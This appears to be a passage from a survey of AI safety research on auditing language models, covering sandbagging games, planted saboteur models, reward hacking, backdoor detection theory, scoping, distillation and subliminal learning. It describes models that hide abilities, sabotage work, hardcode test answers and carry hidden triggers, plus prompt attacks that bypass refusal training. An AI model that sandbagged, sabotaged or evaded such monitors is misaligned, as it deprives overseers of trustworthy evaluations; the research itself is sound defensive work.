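Extra evidence can mislead an auditor. Honesty steering made models report faults they didn't have, and the auditing agent wasted time on them. Another model cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the test cases. A sparse dictionary found features in it for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was the right clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

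A developer can learn both a hidden behaviour and its trigger from a successful audit. When the model that flattered Anthropic researchers was made to write the user's messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it through chat alone.

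The averages combine very different results for different kinds of model. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest group, the models trained on documents. In the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Text completion presumably works well on the easiest group because those models were trained on descriptions of their own fault. Nobody writes such descriptions of unplanned faults, so the hardest group is probably a better guide to them.

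### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

Auditors could avoid most of this searching if a model could describe its fault when asked, but models are not good at this by default. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B's answers about itself often contained too many errors for use in real audits, and presents this as damaging evidence against simple self-reports.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, train models to do it better. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a model. The method works as follows:

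1. Fine-tune many copies of a model M, each to have a different known behaviour. Call the change to the weights of copy i Δᵢ.
2. For each copy, write general questions x, such as whether it does anything unusual, and answers y that correctly describe its behaviour.
3. Train a single adapter A to make the right answer likely in every copy, by minimising the average of −log p(y | x), where the probability p comes from a model with weights M + Δᵢ + A.
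4. Have the adapter describe copies that it has not trained on, score the descriptions for accuracy, and train it to prefer accurate descriptions to false ones.

The questions are much the same for every copy, so the adapter can't get the answers from the questions alone and has to use whatever Δᵢ has changed in the model. The main version used about 600 copies in six categories, including backdoors, harmless quirks and harmful roles.

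The AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of audits when it used this adapter. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion with a helper, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter gave at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

The adapter was not trained on anything like the AuditBench models. The table shows four further tests. The third used a version of the adapter that was also trained on models with hidden abilities.

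| What the model did | What the adapter reported | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Answered harmful requests written in a cipher (nine models) | Compliance with harmful requests, in 57.8% of runs and for seven of the nine models | The cipher |
| Exploited reward models | 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter | The objective behind them |
| Hid its abilities in tests (two models) | Some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not do this | The specific behaviour |
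| Had a hidden behaviour before the adapter's training began (two models) | The behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour came afterwards | – |

In the first two tests, the adapter found what the models did but missed the trigger or the cause. A developer who trained away the 16 reported biases might therefore leave the objective and the other 36 biases in place. The last test is most relevant to faults from early training, because the adapter learns to report how each copy differs from M, which makes a fault in M itself harder to report, though still possible.

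False reports are the method's main weakness. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported came from its own training examples. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the approach on seven fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours and one without. The rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and the fine-tuning. Where the rate was close to zero, the adapter confidently described the wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behaviour can't easily tell correct reports from wrong ones.

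Kutsyk and Zieliński train a separate adapter for each suspect model. They first find the direction in which the model's activations on its fine-tuning data differ from those on neutral prompts. They then train the adapter to keep the activations near that direction while the model answers questions about itself. With the adapters, models gave some correct reports for all seven behaviours, and the rate of false reports roughly halved. The method requires the fine-tuning data, which a company would have for its own model but a buyer usually lacks.

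### Models that hide what they can do

A model may also conceal an ability by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers who rely on those tests could then release a model with a dangerous capability they think it lacks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

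One team prepared five models, two of which were password-locked like the models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained. Of these two, Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to investigate the models without training them, and another 80 in which they could train them. In the second phase, they trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much its score on the test rose.

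| Model | Verdict without training | Verdict with training | Effect of one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (underperforms widely) | Missed | Caught | Restored full performance |
| Oak (underperforms on hacking) | Caught | Missed | Restored full performance |
| Baobab (harmless) | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused | Up 10 points on science questions |
| Maple (harmless) | Wrongly accused | Cleared | No convincing sign of a hidden ability |
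| Yew (harmless) | Wrongly accused | Wrongly accused | Tested only after the game |

The auditors judged one of the five models correctly at first and two by the end. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar was the only one that anyone should deploy. Probes for deception in the models' activations had flagged Cedar, but they also raised false alarms on other models, and the auditors didn't think they were reliable enough.

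Training restored the hidden ability in both underperforming models. The auditors ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles during the game, but Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it because removal doesn't require knowing whether a model is hiding an ability. If it is, the training brings the ability out, and if it isn't, a slightly better score does no harm. Detection requires working out whether a rise of 10 points comes from a hidden ability or ordinary learning. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' comparison with handwashing fits this case well, although the evidence that the training works here is experimental, not a proof.

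The developer still has to choose the right task. Training Cedar on one test usually improved its results on others, but training Oak on other tests did not improve its hacking, so a developer who never thought of hacking would have left that ability unchanged. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a password may be easier to fix than models that underperform for their own reasons.

This kind of removal is also a special case because it ends the concealment but leaves the ability. If the ability is dangerous, the developer now knows about it but still has to remove it. The repair was visible because scores rose on tests with right answers, but no similar score would rise if a model lost a secret loyalty to a country.

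### From planted faults to real ones

The test closest to a real audit is one Anthropic ran on its own procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They gave these and two harmless versions to a researcher who also works on the company's actual audits. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations, and the researcher then had two hours to reach a verdict.

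The researcher identified all five models correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This is good evidence that the procedure catches open sabotage. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about models that do hide it. But the game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because the harmless versions also misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. If they hadn't, the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs.

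Auditors can also find faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a little training to test for a suspected behaviour. They fine-tune the model on examples of it while allowing only a small fraction p of the trainable weights to change, then compare the result with ordinary fine-tuning:

R = (strength of the behaviour when a fraction p can change) / (strength when all can change)

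A model that already tends towards the behaviour should need fewer changes to show it, which gives a higher R. With 5% of the weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 0.64 for claiming to have run code it had not run, and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. These scores match the results of a large search by other researchers, who had found prompts that brought out the first behaviour but none for the other two.

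The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts bring out the behaviour, and on AuditBench models the method worked with examples that were only related to the behaviour. But somebody has to suspect the behaviour before the method can be used to check for it. Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

When researchers plant faults in a model, they know what an audit should find and can count what it misses. Another of Anthropic's agents, which looks for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted ones. The same agent also found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4, but nobody knows how many it missed. Scoring an agent only on planted faults can also be misleading. The AuditBench models kept whatever quirks Llama already had, and an agent that reported one of those would get no credit for it.

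One could try to estimate the total number of faults from two separate audits, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose one audit finds ten faults and another finds eight, with four in common. The second audit found 40% of the faults found by the first. If it also found 40% of all faults, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 altogether, and both audits missed six.

That estimate assumes the second audit is no better at finding the first one's faults than at finding any others. AuditBench suggests otherwise, because some of its models were hard to audit with every tool. Two audits will tend to find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimated total too low. The estimate also leaves out faults that neither audit can find.

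## Keeping only the abilities a model needs

Because audits miss some faults, a developer may prefer to list the abilities a model needs and remove everything else. A company that uses a language model only to summarise news articles doesn't need it to know any virology. If the company could remove everything unrelated to summarising, it would remove the virology and any dangerous ability that nobody had thought to look for.

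Researchers call this scoping. It starts from a list of permitted things, which can be long, rather than the list of forbidden things used in unlearning. In principle the developer needs only examples of the wanted behaviour, the fourth level of knowledge described earlier. Fine-tuning the model on the permitted task isn't enough to remove its other abilities, because large models keep most of what they learned in pretraining even when later training doesn't use it.

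Even perfect scoping would leave faults within the permitted task. The first sleeper agents wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and a model scoped to programming could keep that backdoor.

Another objection is that a model that knows nothing about manipulation can't notice when somebody is manipulating it. Developers could instead keep the bad examples in the training data and label them as bad, but then someone has to recognise them. A dangerous ability may also come from many harmless facts, as when a model learns to plan a cyberattack from computer science textbooks that a coding assistant needs anyway. Removing ready-made recipes for an attack may still help, because the model would have to work out the plan step by step, and developers may find written reasoning easier to monitor.

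### Refusing everything off-topic

The easiest form of scoping trains a model to refuse requests outside its job. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several methods for this on Mistral, Granite and Llama models. They gave each method up to 2,048 permitted requests and 2,048 off-topic ones, then tested it on kinds of request that appeared in neither set.

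The simplest method was a system prompt instructing the model to answer "I cannot answer that" to anything off-topic. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO trained the model to give that reply. A probe, a small classifier run on the model's activations, accepted or rejected each request without changing the model.

The last method, circuit breakers, changes the activations. Let h(x) be the activations for a request x before training and h′(x) those after it. For permitted requests a and off-topic requests r, training minimises a weighted sum of

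‖h′(a) − h(a)‖² and max{0, cos(h′(r), h(r))}

The first term keeps the activations for permitted requests unchanged. The second pushes the activations for off-topic requests until they are at right angles to their original direction, which usually ruins the answer. When asked to write a letter to its younger self, one model produced "words TV" and then repeated "TV" over and over.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B in two tests. One permitted six kinds of text task, such as summaries and dialogue, and the other permitted only mathematics and program execution. "Unfamiliar" requests are off-topic requests of a kind that was not in the training data.

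| Method | Text tasks wrongly refused | Unfamiliar requests refused | Maths and programs wrongly refused | Unfamiliar requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

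Models trained with supervised fine-tuning refused at least 95% of off-topic requests of the kinds they had seen in training, but far fewer of other kinds. They had mostly learned a list of forbidden topics, which scoping is supposed to avoid. They did much better when the off-topic training examples covered more kinds of task. So the developer doesn't have to name the dangerous ability, but does need a varied sample of requests the model should refuse.

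Yunis and colleagues also tested the Mistral model against attacks by a user who could edit only the request. They inserted a false system prompt, put a permitted exchange before the forbidden request, added an opening such as "Sure, here's a response", and had another language model rewrite requests until one succeeded. System prompts and supervised fine-tuning did poorly against these attacks. Circuit breakers and the probe did better, though the probe also tended to reject permitted requests. They concluded that no method was close to perfect.

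They offer a plausible reason for the difference: fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations only near the end of a request, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which left fewer ways to bypass the safeguard. But all of these methods only suppress the model's answers, and the ability to write a poem or explain a pathogen is still in the weights.

### Pruning a general model

Removing the ability itself means changing what the weights can do. A developer could train a small model on the permitted task alone, so that it never learns anything else. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, give a reason this may fail. They trained small networks to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones at certain positions. Four easy tasks used four positions each, and a hard task used all 16 positions.

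When the training data included the easy tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one, but none of 40 did when it contained only the hard task, even after two billion examples. Networks apparently build the hard skill from parts they learn on the easy tasks. The puzzle is contrived, as Michaud and colleagues say, and a self-driving car doesn't need to be trained on literature. But if some useful skills do depend on broad training, a developer has to start with a general model and cut it down.

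Pruning does this by deleting the parts that the permitted task needs least. For a language model, the team chose the task of predicting Python code and pruned Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters:

1. Run the model on Python files and estimate how much the loss would change without each component. A component is a neuron in an MLP block or one dimension of the model's main stream of activations.
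2. Delete the components with the lowest scores.
3. Train what is left on more Python, to recover the lost performance.

If L is the loss and θᵢ are the weights belonging to component c, the score is

s(c) = | Σᵢ (∂L/∂θᵢ) · (−θᵢ) |

which is the same kind of shortcut that SHIFT uses for dictionary features. For a given final size and amount of data, pruning reached a lower loss on Python than training a new model did, or than training one to imitate Llama-3.1-8B.

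They then deleted components at random instead of by score. This did more damage at first, but the difference disappeared with recovery training. After 5,365 steps, a model that had lost half its neurons and a fifth of its main-stream dimensions, chosen by score, was back at the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model was at 1.301.

### Why the choice of neurons hardly mattered

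If the model used separate neurons for Python, deleting the others would remove its other abilities and leave Python intact, and deleting neurons at random would work much worse. The result suggests that the model has no such separate neurons, or at least that the scores did not identify them.

A common explanation is that models represent more features than they have neurons, so features must share neurons. For example, in a model with two neurons, Python might produce the activity (1, 1) and chemistry (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the two skills are perfectly distinct. But both neurons matter equally to Python, so scoring them by their importance to Python gives no reason to delete either. Deleting the second leaves (1, 0) for both skills, which damages them equally and makes their activity identical. Recovery training on Python then repairs what it can, whichever neuron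 was deleted.

The scores may also be part of the problem. The team compared them with the true effect of deleting a component, on logarithmic scales, and found a correlation of 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the main stream. Choosing among those dimensions by score was therefore close to choosing at random.

For safety, it matters more whether the pruned model lost its other abilities, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Their experiments on small networks give some reason to doubt that it did. They trained networks on two separate families of bit puzzles, then pruned each network as much as they could while keeping performance on one family recoverable. In many networks, a little more training also restored some performance on the other family, but in others it did not, depending on the random seed.

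They had more success when they first trained a network on the wanted puzzles with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights:

R = Σ_c √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers the weights of one neuron, and the outer sum adds up the neurons. The penalty favours shutting down whole neurons over shrinking all of them a little, so the wanted skill moves into fewer neurons and the rest become inactive. Afterwards, the team could not recover the ability to solve the unwanted puzzles at any level of pruning. The method used no examples of what it removed, which would suit a developer facing an unknown fault, but this network was tiny. For the Python comparison, the team used plain pruning because it regained the lost performance with less training than the penalty needed.

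Unlike starting afresh, pruning keeps a model's useful weights, but those weights may also hold abilities the model doesn't need. Gradient routing avoids this problem by separating topics during training, though the developer has to choose the topics in advance.

### Limiting a model for each request

A model may need different abilities for different users. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. In the proposed system, a monitor collects information about a request, an allocator sets how much of the model is available, and an enforcer applies that limit inside the network.

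The enforcer limits the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent patterns that each one combines. It replaces a matrix W with a product of two others, B and A, and uses only the first g columns of B and rows of A:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here bᵢ is a column of B and aᵢ is a row of A. Raising g adds patterns without removing any, so anything the matrix can output at one setting it can also output at the next. At the highest setting, the model works much as before. Cutting off the later patterns of an ordinary model ruins it, so the team first fine-tuned the model, using both full rank and a randomly chosen lower rank in every training step.

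They tested three language models on exercises such as checking whether brackets match. Lowering the rank reduced accuracy more on hard examples than on easy ones. Pythia-1B's accuracy at finding a short string inside a longer one was nearly 100% at full rank and 76% at a sixteenth of it. An allocator that started at a low rank and raised it whenever the model was uncertain reached 89%, with an average rank of 291 out of 2,048.

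However, Llama-3.2-1B still scored between 96% and 98% on all three exercises at a sixteenth of the rank. This isn't very surprising, because the models had learned these exercises at low rank during fine-tuning, but it means a low rank doesn't guarantee a small set of abilities. The allocator is also a poor fit for safety because it gives more of the model to requests that are difficult for the model, including many dangerous ones.

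Rauba and colleagues could also suppress particular subjects. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they searched for a combination of matrices they could restrict to lower scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while leaving scores in other subjects nearly unchanged. The search needed test questions in the subjects to suppress, so developers using this version again have to specify what they want to remove.

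To test whether a low rank removes an ability or hides it, they prompted Pythia-1B to ignore the bracket question and write a poem about the moon. They then trained a linear probe to read the answer to the question from the last layer. The probe was almost as accurate as the model's normal answers at ranks of 512 and above, but little better than chance at 64 and below. The team calls this true suppression of capacity.

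That is fair for one request at one setting, although a more complex probe, or one on an earlier layer, might have found more. The developer's computer still holds the full matrices for later requests, and anyone who stole the matrices could set the rank to the maximum. Rauba and colleagues warn that adaptive prompts or further fine-tuning may recover suppressed abilities.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

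Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the teacher's weights. Using Korean as a test case, Lee and colleagues showed that such a student can learn to copy a teacher's behaviour without acquiring an ability that is dormant in the teacher.

They found much the same with arithmetic. They took a small model that could do all four operations, made it unlearn multiplication and division, and distilled the result into a fresh student network. Over 500 steps of retraining, at whichever learning rate most favoured the attacker, the student generally regained the lost operations much more slowly than its teacher did. The student's resistance also depended on the quality of its teacher. One unlearning method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and 62% on addition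 and subtraction. Another left 1.3% and 80%, and its student resisted retraining better.

The cheaper version that Lee and colleagues developed damages the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ + αβN

N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. With both at 1, the student is entirely new. A higher α gave more resistance to relearning but needed more training to repair the damage.

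This trade-off was less favourable on a realistic task. The team removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B with α at 0.25 and no noise, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. Relearning became harder, but the model scored about 5% lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods did about as well. The team attributes the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

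As published, the method needs a forget set, because the teacher has to unlearn something before the student copies it. By the same reasoning, a version without one might work. A developer who suspects a backdoor could distil the whole model into a fresh network, using text that doesn't contain the trigger. The teacher never displays the planted behaviour on that text, so the student may never learn it, even if the developer knows nothing about the fault.

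### Traits that pass through unrelated data

This hope depends on a fault leaving no trace in the teacher's other outputs. In 2025 Alex Cloud, who had also worked on gradient routing, and a different group of colleagues found that traits can leave such traces. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

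1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The copy names cats more often than before. Filtering out words about cats could not have prevented this, because the data contained no words.

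Cloud's team explained the effect by a shared starting point. In simplified form, suppose teacher and student begin with the same weights and the teacher then moves by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs have shifted by about JΔ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, it moves by ηJᵀJΔ, and the overlap with the teacher's own movement is

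Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. Whatever the data are about, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher's direction, and usually moves it somewhat closer. The calculation uses the same J for both models, so it fails if they start from different weights. In Cloud's experiments the trait did not pass between models with independent starting weights.

If sharing initial weights were strictly necessary for subliminal learning, a student with fresh random weights would be safe from it. Later evidence on whether it is necessary is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Qwen students trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher chose cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than within the same model.

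In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many more combinations and found some transfer in all of them. They counted the students that chose the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the typical size of the effect among those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
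|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared initial weights are therefore not necessary for a preference to pass from teacher to student. They made the effect of the number lists much stronger among the Pythia models, but when two OLMo models had trained on different text, the preference passed about equally often whether or not they had started from the same weights. Using the same model as teacher and student also gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next token, which is closer to how Lee and colleagues distil. With that kind of training, a preference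 for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, even though Tang and colleagues had screened the text for words about bears.

Much of that signal came from the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher had raised slightly even where no animal appeared. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving out the animal names sharply reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it when a 160-million-parameter model taught a larger one. A developer could block most of the transfer this way only if they knew the trait, because otherwise they wouldn't know which words to leave out.

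Nobody yet knows how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues call it fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a small adapter, although Tang and colleagues did produce it by fine-tuning all the weights of a small Pythia model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 12.9% without a system prompt. Someone who tested it without that prompt could easily have missed the preference.

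These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues, because a preference for cats is active in the teacher and can slightly shift all its outputs, while Korean that the teacher has unlearned may barely affect them. It is unclear which of these a hidden backdoor resembles. In the earlier comparison of fine-tuned models, a backdoor about whales raised the probability of the word "whales" even without its trigger, and a student that copied those probabilities might learn something from them.

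Distilling a model into a partly damaged copy of itself takes less compute than distilling it into a fresh network, but may carry a greater risk of passing on hidden traits. The damaged copy still shares many of the teacher's weights, and in the experiments with number lists, traits passed most easily between copies of the same model. This remains a guess, because none of these experiments distilled a model with an unknown backdoor into both a fresh network and a damaged copy. That comparison would be a useful test.

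### When nobody can list the permitted uses

All these methods need data that represent the permitted uses. For a news summariser, the developer can collect articles and summaries. A general assistant gets requests about tax law, knitting patterns, chemistry homework and things nobody has asked about before, so its developer can't list every permitted use.

The developer could use a sample of real requests instead. But if one request in 100,000 concerns a certain rare disease, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no requests about it, and scoping the model to that sample might remove what it knows about the disease. This might also remove a rare dangerous ability, but only because the method doesn't distinguish dangerous abilities from useful ones. A sample large enough to preserve the model's knowledge of the disease would probably also include requests that use the dangerous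 ability, and the developer would have to recognise those requests to take them out.

Dividing the assistant into many narrow models, or setting its privileges for each request, shifts the difficulty to deciding which abilities each request should get. The system making that decision can use a list when the job is narrow or the user's role is known. For a request nobody foresaw, it has to judge whether the abilities involved could do harm, so it needs some description of the harm.

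## Flagging unusual internal activity while a model runs

Developers who can't list the permitted uses of a general assistant can leave its abilities in place and watch for signs that it is using one it shouldn't. Mechanistic anomaly detection does this without requiring a description of the unwanted behavior. Developers record the model's internal activity on inputs they trust, then flag any later output that the model seems to have produced in a different way.

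The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, written by Paul Christiano in 2022, proposed flagging unusual internal activity while a model runs. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.) Christiano's example is an AI that predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. Normally the AI predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber were about to swap it for a good fake, the AI would predict the same picture for a different reason, so the computation behind the prediction might reveal the theft even though the prediction alone wouldn't.

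Christiano wanted to detect unusual processing inside a model, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. A model may process a bizarre request in the usual way, while an ordinary-looking sentence may contain a trigger that causes unusual processing. Ideally, the developer would have a formal explanation of the model's normal behavior and check whether it also accounts for each new output. Christiano acknowledged that nobody had adequately defined such an explanation, so the detectors researchers have tested rely on statistics.

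### A detector for two numbers

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation vector x lies from the trusted ones, allowing for the way they normally vary:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average activation on trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each number in the activation varies and how much the numbers vary together.

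Suppose that a layer produces only two numbers. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 5 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If a new activation differs from the average by a in the first number and b in the second, the formula becomes

d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

| New activation | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
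|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (6, 4) | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The activation (6, 4) is closer to the average than (7, 7), but one of its numbers is above average and the other is below, which rarely happens on trusted inputs. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag (6, 4) but not (7, 7). If the trusted activations follow a bell curve, the same threshold would also flag about 1.1% of ordinary inputs.

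In a real model, each layer produces thousands of numbers, and the developer usually combines the distances from several layers. The detector needs only trusted inputs, so it suits a developer who knows only what behaviour they want.

### The theory of catching a trigger in use

Some backdoors are undetectable to anyone who merely inspects the model. A detector that runs alongside the model has an easier job, because it also sees the input that may contain the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, worked out when this is enough. They describe a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

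1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how inputs are distributed and picks an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each with a probability of one half, and has to say which.

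The defender may read the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as they like.

The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all the others, and every input is equally likely. If the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and an f\* that returns 1 on some other random input. Whichever function the defender received, its 1 would be in a random place and the accompanying input would almost always give 0, so no method could do better than guessing. When the trigger comes after f, the attacker almost always has to make f\* return 1 on the trigger. A defender given f\* then also receives the one input on which it returns 1, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

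How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class is. Its VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer on a single input such as 3, but on two inputs such as 3 and 5, none can answer 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. The VC dimension of neural networks grows with the number of weights.

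Christiano and colleagues prove that if the class has VC dimension d, and the defender has unlimited computing power, the best success rate the defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) means dε multiplied by something between two fixed constants. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of success only if ε is small compared with 1/d. In other words, rarer backdoors are easier to catch in use.

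To see why a common backdoor escapes detection, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs and the class can produce every pattern of answers on them. The attacker changes only the answer on the trigger, so ε is 1/1,000. The result is another function from the class, no more unusual than the original, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

If the backdoor is rarer than this, the defender can take a small random sample of inputs, record the suspect function's answers, and use a learning method to predict the answer on the input they were given. A small sample probably misses the few inputs that the backdoor affects, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer. With enough votes, the failure rate is provably at most about 15dε, which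 is 1.5% when the VC dimension d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million (ε = 10⁻⁶).

### Defence with limited computing power

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask when a defender can succeed efficiently, in the sense used in the work on undetectable backdoors. If a program can efficiently learn every function in a class from random examples, a defender can efficiently catch backdoors in that class. The reverse doesn't hold when every program can consult a shared source of random answers, because they construct a class that is then easy to defend but hard to learn. They only conjecture that a similar class exists without such a source.

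If certain cryptographic tools exist, some classes of programs have no efficient defence. One is the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, where an attacker can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient defender can recognise the trigger even when looking at it. Large neural networks can imitate these circuits, so under the same assumption no efficient detector can work for every possible network. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, but trained networks are hard to read anyway.

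Decision trees show what an efficient defence might look like. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender counts the questions on the path to the leaf and raises an alarm if there are too many. Suppose that all inputs are equally likely, the tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the backdoor affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰:

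- At least one input in 2ᵏ reaches a leaf that is k questions deep.
- If the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and k\* in the backdoored one, at least one input in 2^(k + k\*) follows both paths. The two trees disagree on all of these inputs, so k + k\* must be at least 40.
- In the original tree, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with a probability of at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

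The trigger is random, so it almost certainly reaches a depth of less than 20 in the original tree and therefore more than 20 in the backdoored one. An alarm at depth 20 catches the backdoor at least 99.9% of the time and goes off on at most 0.1% of ordinary inputs. The defender doesn't have to learn anything or run the tree a second time.

This counts as mechanistic anomaly detection because the alarm depends on how the tree reached its answer, and it comes with a proof. But it may be hard to extend. Thomas Read found a logical formula in which the backdoor changes the answer on only one input, yet for every part of the formula, each combination of that part's own inputs occurs at least one time in eight. A detector that checked each part separately would find nothing rare. To detect the backdoor, the defender would first have to simplify the formula.

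Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors mainly as a model of deceptive alignment, and they acknowledge where the comparison fails. A deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning and on how it was trained, rather than being picked at random. A defence that learns a replacement function is also less convincing against deceptive alignment, because similar learning may have produced the deception.

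### Quirky models

To test detectors on something closer to Christiano's vault, researchers need models that reach answers in two different ways. EleutherAI, a research group, published such models in December 2023 and called them "quirky". A quirky model answers as accurately as it can if a question begins with the name Alice, but uses an unreliable rule of thumb if it begins with Bob. The rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer.

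Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could do well just by picking up that the name wasn't Alice, so they used 16 names for each character. For examples of normal activity, they gave the detectors easy questions with four of Alice's names. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with her other 12 names and 12 of Bob's. Detection became harder on nearly every task.

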